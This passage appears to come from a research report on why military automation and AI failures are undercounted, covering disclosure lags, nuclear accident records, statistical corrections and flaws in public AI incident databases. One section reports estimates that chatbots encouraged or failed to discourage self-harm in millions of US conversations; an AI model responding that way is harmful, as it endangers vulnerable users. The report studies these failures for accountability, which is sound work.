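Famous cases can also bring less famous ones to light. Hart and Goldwater listed the conferences of October 1979 and March 1980 while investigating the June 1980 alarms. The 1980 explosion of a Titan II nuclear missile in its silo in Arkansas led to two lists of nuclear weapon accidents. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013) says it was the reason the Pentagon compiled an official list, and NTI's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* says it prompted the journalist Eric Schlosser to request records that gave him a much longer list. Similarly, a study cited in *The FlightFinder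 Occurrence Corpus* found that accidents in US commercial aviation help predict later voluntary reports.

We therefore know most about the periods around a famous failure. The cluster of known false alarms in 1979 and 1980 does not show that NORAD's equipment was worse in those years than in, say, 1974.

### Harmless failures and the wait for records

A harmless failure with no famous case nearby can go undisclosed for decades. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski that a computer mistake in a radar system had set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference that afternoon. Officials declassified the note in 2013. Odom called the conference the third of the year, but the NORAD figures Marsh published in 1985 show only two for all of 1978. Either NORAD's figures leave one out or Odom counted differently.

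Three months before that note, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. The State Department (2024) released the volume containing this memorandum 46 years later. Thule is presumably one of the seven, but the other six are little known.

Getting records is slow even when the event is famous. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning* describes a request for documents about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Most agencies replied that they had none, and the National Archives took about three years to release 38 pages. Outsiders also can't request records of a failure they haven't heard of.

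Sometimes a paper about one event mentions another. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memorandum declassified in 2013, Odom (1979) described the October alarm on the day it happened. He added that a few weeks earlier a different radar had reported a track with "high confidence" for an object that was falling out of orbit. Hart and Goldwater do not include that incident in their list of four conferences.

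Other failures, such as most of NORAD's computer faults before June 1980, will never come out because nobody wrote them down.

### Quick news of the event, slow news of the cause

The Gettysburg shootdown became public within hours, but its cause did not. Fabey, a reporter for Janes, quotes US Central Command as saying the same day that the cruiser had "mistakenly fired on" the F/A-18. Nobody died, but two aviators had ejected in the middle of a carrier strike group, so thousands of sailors would soon have known. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, 347 days after the event, according to its *USS Gettysburg (CG 64)* page.

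The investigation still leaves it unclear whether to call this an automation failure. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the jet was labeled a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile on board the cruiser. A Navy statement quoted by Janes blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. Seck adds that investigators found the captain had "low situational awareness" and his team could not help him regain it. These findings all concern people, although Seck also reports failed equipment. Someone compiling a list of automation failures today could reasonably include the shootdown or leave it out, whereas in January 2025 they would have had to guess.

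The Navy's statement also mentions a near miss of another friendly aircraft. If that had happened on its own, it would have been much easier to keep secret.

Early accounts can also mislead. After the alarm of November 1979, sources told The New York Times that it had not been urgent enough to notify senior officials. The National Security Archive considers this misleading because it believes the alarm reached Brzezinski, though the call to him may have been in June 1980. The press reports especially worried Brezhnev, who complained to Carter.

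Secret and public accounts differ about the cause of the October alarm. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, wrote that the cause was still undetermined and that a falling Soviet space object looked less likely than before, since the software should have been able to distinguish such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to an old rocket body. They may have had the results of a longer inquiry, but their account gave readers no sign of the earlier doubt.

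### How the list of nuclear weapon accidents grew

Nuclear weapon accidents are a clear example of how much shorter a public list can be than an internal one. Most of them are not automation failures, since many began with a dropped bomb or a crashed aircraft.

The Pentagon's public list has 32 nuclear weapons accidents from 1950 to 1980, or about one a year. Eric Schlosser came to distrust that number after he used a Freedom of Information Act request to obtain an internal record of about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967, or about two a week (Drollette, 2023, *Interview with Eric Schlosser*). Two leading safety engineers at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, had never seen the record and had not heard of many of the events in it.

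Much of the gap exists because many of the entries are minor. In the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), one incident was a forklift pushing boxes of bomb castings off a trailer, and many others involved inert training weapons. But some were very serious. In one, a bomb accidentally fell from an aircraft and its explosives went off on impact, injuring civilians.

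Some entries, however, cover more than one event. One covers three separate crashes in which aircraft burned with live weapons aboard. Another, about a bomb trolley that broke away from its truck, mentions five similar incidents. Schlosser also says that people rarely wrote down routine mistakes, so even the internal record must be incomplete.

Other estimates count weapons, events or both. Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) cites a report that Sandia ordered in 1970, which found that at least 1,200 weapons were in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) gives at least 700 significant events, involving 1,250 weapons, for about the same period. Both figures probably come from the same research. The 700 is the fairest comparison with the official 32 because it leaves out trivial mishaps,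 and it is still about 22 times as large.

The official 32 are not simply the worst of the 700. Schlosser points out that 16 of the 32 could not have caused a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear core. The list omits the fire at Lakenheath, which engulfed a hydrogen bomb under a parked fighter. The US and British governments both denied that the fire had happened. One entry in the internal record appears to describe it. In that entry, fuel tanks dropped from a parked fighter, one ruptured and caught fire, and part of the bomb's casing melted. But the entry gives no date or place, so a reader who had never heard of the Lakenheath fire could not have learned from it that a fire had happened there.

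The Goldsboro accident, in which a bomber broke up in the air and released two hydrogen bombs, is on the official list. But a 1969 memo about it became public only decades later, when Schlosser obtained it. The memo concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The National Security Archive notes that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

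Maggelet (2014), in *Anti-Nuclear Hysteria Versus the Historical Facts*, calls many of Schlosser's claims "ludicrous" and argues that the accident reports undercut stories such as the one in which the 1980 missile explosion almost incinerated Arkansas. This dispute is about how close particular accidents came to a nuclear explosion, and it does not affect the length of the internal record, which the military compiled itself.

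Multiplying the known automation failures by 22 would be wrong, because that factor came as much from the Pentagon's definition of a nuclear accident as from secrecy. There is also no official list of automation failures to start from.

### Estimating recent events from their lags

Recent failures are the hardest to count because many have not yet been disclosed. Statisticians call the resulting undercount right truncation. It makes the number of known failures fall towards the present even if failures are as common as ever.

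The correction is simple if one knows how quickly events become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of failures are public within two years, and that six failures from two years ago are public now. The estimated total is

6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

so about nine are still hidden. Older failures need a smaller correction, as in this table, which is also invented:

| Year of failure | Share public by 2026 | Known failures | Estimated failures |
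|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 2016 | 80% | 8 | 10 |
| 2024 | 40% | 6 | 15 |

The known failures fall from 9 to 6 while the estimated failures rise from 10 to 15. Someone who looked only at the known failures would conclude that the automation was getting safer.

The estimate of 15 is rough even if the 40% figure is exactly right. If each failure has a 40% chance of being public, a total of anywhere from 8 to 28 failures could plausibly include six known ones.

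The share has to come from past lags. In the table of real events, eight of the 12 became public within two years, counting the crash at Goldsboro. At that share, six known failures would imply only nine in all. But the table includes only events that became public, and half of them are famous, so their lags must be much shorter than usual. Lags for recent events also look too short. A failure from 2016 cannot yet have a known lag of more than ten years, and any event since about 1974 with a lag as long as Lakenheath's would still be secret.

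The method also assumes that all kinds of failure become public equally fast. If all six known failures were fatal, and fatal failures nearly always become public within days, then six is close to the total number of fatal failures, but the number of nonfatal ones remains unknown. Disclosure speed can also change over time. DOT&E probably lengthened future delays when it restricted access to its reports in 2026.

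A more basic problem is that even complete data on disclosure lags cannot reveal failures that will never be disclosed. Suppose there were 30 failures in 2024 and half will stay secret for ever. Six of the other 15 are public now. A historian who eventually had the lags for all 15 would find that 40% had come out within two years. Dividing six by 40% gives an estimate of 15 failures for 2024, which is the number that will ever be disclosed but only half the true total.

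### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture can, in principle, estimate how many events were never disclosed. Biologists developed it to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

With incidents, two lists take the place of the two catches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one list has 40 failures and another has 30, and that 12 appear on both. The longer list therefore includes 12 of the 30 failures on the shorter one, or 40%. If the shorter list is a fair sample of all failures, the longer one should include about 40% of all failures too. The total is then

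40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. Allowing only for chance, the total could be roughly 65 to 130.

The method works only if appearing on one list does not make a failure more likely to appear on the other. Lists that draw on the same press reports break this rule. If the two lists had 24 failures in common instead of 12, the estimate would be

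40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

and since the lists would name 46 failures, only four would seem to be missing. The two main lists of drone crashes have this problem, because Drone Wars UK used The Washington Post's database as a source.

Secrecy also makes the estimate too low. Suppose there were 100 failures and the military hid 50 of them so well that no list could include them. Two independent lists of 40 and 30, drawn from the other 50, would share about 24 failures, and the estimate would again be 50. From the lists alone, nobody could tell whether the estimate was low because the compilers had copied the same newspapers or because half the failures were secret.

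Lists that cover different territory cause the opposite error, an overestimate of hidden cases. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* merges civil accident records from many countries into 279,485 occurrences. Only 10,757 of these, about 4%, appear in more than one authority's records. Each country's investigators mostly cover their own territory, so the small overlap is not evidence that a vast number of accidents are missing. Its author, Denys Kolomiiets, chose not to use capture-recapture to estimate how many accidents every authority had missed. The global compilations that might have served as independent lists were already among his sources.

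Somebody also has to decide which entries describe the same event. If the compiler of the invented lists missed three of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. Entries like the one in the internal nuclear record that seems to describe Lakenheath would be very hard to match with those in any other list.

Nobody seems to have applied either method to military automation failures, though a classified or obscure study may exist. The public material is poorly suited to both, because any two public lists would rely on much the same news reports and declassified files, and most of the failures on them are known because they came out quickly. People inside a military could do better, for instance by matching a warning centre's log against the repair records of the contractor that maintains its computers. That would still miss any fault that neither group noticed.

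Mengesha and colleagues say that when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate and report that as a finding. The range for the total number of military automation failures is probably that wide. The internal nuclear record was about 30 times as long as the public list, though it covered only a third as much time, and no public information rules out a larger gap for automation.

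### Civil aviation as a yardstick

Civil aviation shows how complete a record can be when governments have agreed to publish accident reports, as they have in an annex to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil flying. Even so, only 57% of the 269 commercial accidents that the industry task force classified for 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

Part of the gap could be right truncation. Investigations can take years, and those into the accidents of 2022 and 2023 had the least time to finish, so some of the missing reports may still appear.

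The military equivalent of the 57% would be the share of known failures with a published investigation, like the one on the Gettysburg. Nobody seems to have calculated that share, but it is probably lower because no treaty requires militaries to publish their investigations, and their safety inquiries are normally privileged.

Civil aviation is less thorough in reporting and disclosing events that harm nobody. The European Union's central repository holds about 2.3 million occurrence reports from 65 authorities, but the public cannot see individual records. Many minor events never reach the repository because reporting them is voluntary or weakly enforced. Researchers who interviewed pilots flying in Greece found that fear of blame, stigma and career damage discouraged pilots from reporting incidents.

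## Military cases in public AI incident databases

Two public databases collect AI incidents of every kind, including military ones. They are the closest thing to a ready-made list of military AI failures, but most of their entries come from news stories, so they can include few of the failures that militaries keep secret.

### How people and language models compile the entries

Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or should stay out. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submitted whatever they happened to read. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a handful of people had submitted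 hundreds of reports each, and that the most active were current or former editors.

The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a few people look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. The entries added in that period include fake medical advertisements from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, some of them years old. These additions are not evidence of a sudden rise in AI fraud in the Balkans.

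The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automatic. A news-monitoring service supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models sort the events. An event is an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if the system could plausibly lead to harm. In the same 2026 count, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

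The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so stories about the same event can become separate entries if they are published more than four days apart. Military cases are especially prone to this. The Navy took almost a year to publish its investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown, so a monitor like this could easily list the shootdown twice.

Such errors can be large. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm in the United States and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

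Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, did similar cleaning on a larger scale. They combined the two databases with a third, compiled by hand, and used language models to remove events without harm and merge duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. Their collection begins in 2016, so it contains none of the seven famous military cases.

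### Six filters and a classified targeting error

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to reach a public database. Suppose image-recognition software on a classified network labels a farm truck as a missile launcher, and an aircraft destroys the truck.

- Detection: someone has to find out that it was a farm truck. If nobody visits the site or studies later pictures, the military will record a successful strike.
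- Attribution: someone has to trace the mistake to the software, and not to the pilot, an old map or a bad tip.
- Recording: someone has to write this down, and the record has to survive.
- Disclosure: the record has to reach a person who will report it. Here it is secret, and passing it on may be a crime.
- Capture: a volunteer has to read the story and submit it, or the OECD's news supplier has to pick it up.
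- Scope: the event has to fit the database's definition. This is the easiest filter, since both databases accept damage to property.

The losses multiply. With invented chances of 50%, 40%, 80%, 5%, 60% and 90% for the six filters, in order, the chance of an entry is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.4%

or about one in 230. The people who run the databases control only capture and scope. If they made both perfect, the chance would still be only 0.8%. Raising the chance of disclosure from 5% to 50% would make an entry ten times as likely, but only the military can do that.

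Mengesha and colleagues rate terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for security reasons as moderately likely to be included in incident databases, less likely than a chatbot scandal but more likely than slow, diffuse harms such as biased credit scoring. That rating seems too high for a classified targeting error, because such an error is also hard to detect and attribute.

When a strike kills civilians in public view, reporters disclose the deaths within hours, but it may take years to establish whether AI played any part. Databases can list the strike before then. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged" harm in which an AI system is "implicated", and it also counts near misses. It can therefore include events that were not AI failures, even while it omits nearly all military AI failures.

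### The famous cases as database entries

Petrov's false alarm of 1983 is *Incident 27* in the AI Incident Database. The entry lists the Soviet Union as the developer and deployer of an AI system that harmed "All Life on Earth". On the same page, a researcher applying a classification scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that "the system was not AI." The alarm was an automation failure, but a count of AI failures should leave it out.

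The entry on Petrov's false alarm has 27 news reports, 25 of them from 2017 or later. Petrov died in 2017, and the 35th anniversary of the alarm was in 2018. The two Patriot entries have only three and four reports, although people died in those incidents. The number of reports measures how much journalists wrote about an event, including obituaries published decades later.

The tank story, which is probably a legend, is Incident 29 in the AI Incident Database. The entry describes it as "potentially apocryphal" but still names the US government as developer, deployer and victim. It gives the date as 20 September 2011, which cannot be right because the story was in print by 1992. The date probably comes from Branwen's web page about the legend, which the entry lists under 2011.

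The tank entry's current status is unclear. One of its three attached reports is a 2022 list of former incidents that the editors had downgraded to "issues" after changing their definition of an incident, which suggests they meant to downgrade the tank story too. But the page still presented it as an incident in 2026, so anyone who counts entries without reading them will include it.

The AI Incident Database has two entries on aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003, and both list the wrong service as the deployer. The US Army operates Patriot, but *Incident 444*, on the British Tornado, lists the US Air Force, and *Incident 445*, on the F/A-18, lists the US Navy. In the second entry, an editor may have confused the service that lost the aircraft with the one that shot it down, but that does not explain the first error, because the Tornado belonged to the Royal Air Force.

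The second entry also repeats the simple version of the F/A-18's loss, in which Patriot misidentified the aircraft. Both entries cite the same 2022 Brookings article and have consecutive numbers, so an editor probably added them at the same time, about two decades after the events.

Errors like these distort comparisons between the services, since a search for the Army would miss both shootdowns. Allmendinger and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring the databases' labels and identifying each system's deployer from the attached articles. In one case, the AI Incident Database had listed both Meta and the hackers who exploited its customer-support chatbot as the chatbot's deployers.

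### At least seven military entries, four of them failures

The AI Incident Database's *United States military* page lists three incidents, all dated 2026. The Patriot shootdowns are missing because the editors filed them under the Air Force and the Navy, so the page gives the misleading impression that the US military's AI started failing in 2026.

One of the three cases involves an altered satellite picture, not a military failure. In February 2026 the Tehran Times and social media users spread the picture, which seemed to show a US radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian strike. The news agency AFP and the fact-checkers at Factnameh found that someone had altered an old Google Earth picture of a US site in Bahrain. The database lists the US military among the victims.

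Another entry records a harmless failure of the kind that usually stays secret. In the spring of 2026 a US special operations analyst reportedly used a chatbot to study intelligence about a Chinese ship, and wrote a report that wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the report and called off the operation. As with the NORAD alarms, people checked a wrong output against other information in time. The entry is based on a single source.

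The third concerns a US strike on a school in Iran.

| Entry | Event | Deployer named | Date given | Automation failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Soviet false alarm | Soviet Union | September 1983 | Yes, but not AI |
| 29 | Tank classifier | US government | September 2011 | Probably never happened |
| 444 | Patriot and the Tornado | US Air Force | March 2003 | Yes |
| 445 | Patriot and the F/A-18 | US Navy | April 2003 | Yes |
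| 1492 | Strike on a school in Iran | US military | February 2026 | Unknown |
| 1494 | Fake satellite picture | Tehran Times and others | February 2026 | No |
| 1701 | Chatbot and the ship's cargo | US military | September 2026 | Yes, on one report |

Four of the seven military entries are automation failures, and only the chatbot case clearly involves AI in the modern sense. Other military entries may be listed under different labels, so seven is a minimum.

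Military cases are also a tiny part of the database. Atherton sorted the 109 entries added between February and April 2026 into 11 groups. The largest, with 22 entries, was scams using fake media, and none was for military systems. The Iran war began in those months, but his account covers only fakes about it, such as invented footage and faked pictures of captured US soldiers. The school strike happened on 28 February, but its entry number shows that the editors added it after April.

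### OECD entries without a failure

In January 2026 the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation joined a $200 million funding round for Harmattan AI, which makes military drones. The OECD's *French Defense Firms Expand AI-Powered Autonomous Military Systems* records this as an AI hazard, although nothing had gone wrong, on the grounds that autonomous weapons could plausibly cause harm. The entry has more than two dozen stories attached, mostly from the business press, including one with a headline about the Paris municipal elections.

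The hazard label fits the OECD's definition, which requires only a plausible future harm. But by that reasoning, almost any purchase of weapons with modern software would be a hazard. The number of military hazards recorded will rise when governments spend more on such weapons or newspapers write more about the spending. Hazards make up more than a third of the monitor's entries, so anyone who adds them to the incident count will greatly overstate how much has gone wrong.

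The OECD's entry *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* has the opposite problem, because it combines several separate events into one entry. It covers news from late 2025 about Anduril, a US arms company. Anduril's drones had crashed in tests, the Navy had lost control of unmanned boats running its software, an anti-drone system had started a fire, and Ukrainian forces had stopped using one of its drones. Most of these events are the kind of test failure that outsiders seldom hear about.

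The language model also labelled the attached stories inconsistently. It labelled Yahoo Finance's copy of what seems to be one wire story as a hazard, but the copies in U.S. News & World Report and ThePrint as incidents. Of the first 31 stories in the entry, it labelled 23 as incidents, seven as hazards and one as neither. If the same text can get either label, part of any change in the monitor's incident count may come from the model's labelling.

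The model also tended to treat autonomous drone crashes as AI malfunctions, even though a drone can crash for mechanical reasons, such as losing a propeller.

### The school in Minab and the F-15s in Kuwait

On 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 150 civilians, many of them children. According to the AI Incident Database summary, reporters found that the school was on a US target list. The planners may have mistaken it for a military site because their data were out of date. They were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, reportedly combined with Anthropic's language model Claude. Their use of these systems is evidence that AI was part of the campaign, but not that it chose the school.

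The summary of the OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* goes much further, attributing more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran, presumably from the same strike, to an "AI-enabled target recognition error". But the explanation below it is about a contract for software that finds sea mines, and it classifies the event as a hazard in which no harm had occurred. The model seems to have written the summary from several articles and the explanation from only one.

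At least three accounts of the strike would fit the idea that AI was involved:

- Software looked at a picture of the school and classified it as a military building. This would be an automation failure.
- People had put the building on a target list years earlier and nobody had updated the list. This would be a failure of record-keeping, even if AI helped to plan other strikes.
- Maven took the building from the old list and recommended it as a target. This would be an automation failure because the output was wrong, but better image recognition would not have prevented it.

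Neither database's summary cites an official finding that supports any of these, so AI's role is unconfirmed. The OECD's wording fits only the first, while the possible use of old data fits the other two better.

The death count depends heavily on the attribution, which neither entry establishes. The two Patriot entries account for three deaths, and adding the school brings the total to at least 153.

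It is also unknown whether AI played a role when Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15s the day after the strike, because early reports disagreed on whether a Patriot battery or a fighter jet was responsible. The AI Incident Database's page for the US military does not list the shootdown among the incidents that harmed the military, although the editors might have filed it under the Air Force. Omitting it would be a mistake only if a Patriot battery was responsible.

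Reporters could connect the school strike with well-known AI products, which may be why it entered the database and the F-15s did not. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty, drama and an obvious link to AI among the factors that make an entry likely. A misidentification by a Patriot battery would be at least as relevant to the study of military automation, but the system is decades old and few people think of it as AI.

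### Reporting laws that pass over the military

New laws will do little to fill these gaps. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had laws that require anyone to report AI incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Even without a military exemption, these two laws would not cover most military failures, because an army that uses a model is not its developer and failures such as the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship cause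 no catastrophe.

None of the three laws requires authorities to publish the individual reports, so even if a company reported a military incident, the report might never reach the public databases.

Financial disclosure is another possible route, because many military contractors sell shares in the United States and must tell investors about important risks. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Half of the incidents involved a kind of risk that the company had not disclosed before or after the incident. Contractors have even less reason to report a failure if the only evidence is classified, and the armed forces do not make these filings.

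### Whether biased counts are useful anyway

Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database has not become for AI what accident records are for aviation. News reports seldom contain enough technical detail for an engineer to learn from, and no agency investigates most of the incidents. But they argue that the database is still valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers respond when AI causes harm. They compare similar incidents that did and did not lead to a response, which does not require a complete list.

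This argument works for military cases too. The entry on the F/A-18 includes a report that the pilot's widow sued Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, in 2007. A researcher could use such reports to study who can hold an arms company responsible for a death in combat, regardless of whether the database contains 1% or 50% of all failures.

Mengesha and colleagues claim that if a database misses the same share of events every year, the bias cancels out when one year is compared with another. For example, if 1% of failures become entries and failures rise from 1,000 to 2,000, entries rise from 10 to 20, so both double.

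This arithmetic holds only if the share of failures recorded stays the same. If the share rises from 1% to 2%, entries double even if failures stay at 1,000. The share is unlikely to be stable for military AI. War brings more reporters but also more secrecy, famous AI companies attract coverage that older contractors do not, and DOT&E has restricted access to its old test reports. The editors' searches also change the share, as the Balkan entries show. Biased counts are therefore poor evidence of whether military AI is getting safer, though they are useful for studying how failures happen and what people do about them.

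### Rules for counting military AI incidents

Several rules would prevent the worst mistakes, though each makes the result less impressive or takes more work.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some duplicates is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That is true of the number of military automation failures, which is certainly higher than seven, but not of deaths, because one wrongly attributed strike can add more deaths than all the other entries combined. Their own search for chatbot incidents had a similar problem. The AI Incident Database gave two cases of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries that described general patterns rather than single events accounted for almost all of the increase. Counting only checked entries avoids this problem, but someone has to read each one, and it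 would cut the seven military entries to four.

Each incident needs a grade for how firmly the evidence attributes it to automation. A simple scale would be confirmed, disputed, unknown and ruled out, where "confirmed" means that an investigation or technical evidence traces the event to the automation. The Patriot shootdowns would be confirmed, with a note about the doubts over the F/A-18, and the school and the F-15s would be unknown. Allmendinger and colleagues require an exact quotation from the source for every label, which is a useful safeguard. The main drawback of grading is that someone has to revise the grades as evidence arrives. A cautious list will also offer little information about a new event in the first weeks, when journalists and officials most want an answer.

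Every entry should have one date for the event and another for its disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues found that when they knew both the start of an incident and its date in the database, the database date was typically 117 days later, and in a quarter of cases more than 485 days later. The chatbot's mistake about the ship happened in the spring but is dated September, so a count by quarter would put it in the wrong one. With both dates, a researcher can begin to estimate how many recent events are still undisclosed. But the start date was known for fewer than half of the 9,001 incidents, and in military cases it may be secret.

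A count should also come with a measure of exposure, which can change the conclusion. In the self-harm example, matches in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated, mostly from figures that OpenAI had published, that US users sought support about suicide or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though the total harm grew. These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's, and Mengesha and colleagues rated their confidence as medium.

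Without comparable figures for targeting software, an analyst could use a proxy, such as the number of strikes in a campaign, but that would include strikes that did not involve AI, so often the only honest option is to leave the rate blank.

An analyst should not state a trend when the numbers are very small. Suppose a database gains one confirmed military failure in one year and three in the next. Even if the risk, the amount of use and the reporting had all stayed the same, four events would split at least that unevenly between the two years 63% of the time. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a doubling only when the counts rise from about 15 to 30, and even then the cause could be more use or better reporting.

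Declining to state a trend can also mislead, because a minister who hears that there is no trend may think that there is no problem. The analyst should say which data are missing. For the seven military entries, the missing data are the number of times each system was used, the dates of the events that are still secret, and an official account of what happened in Minab.
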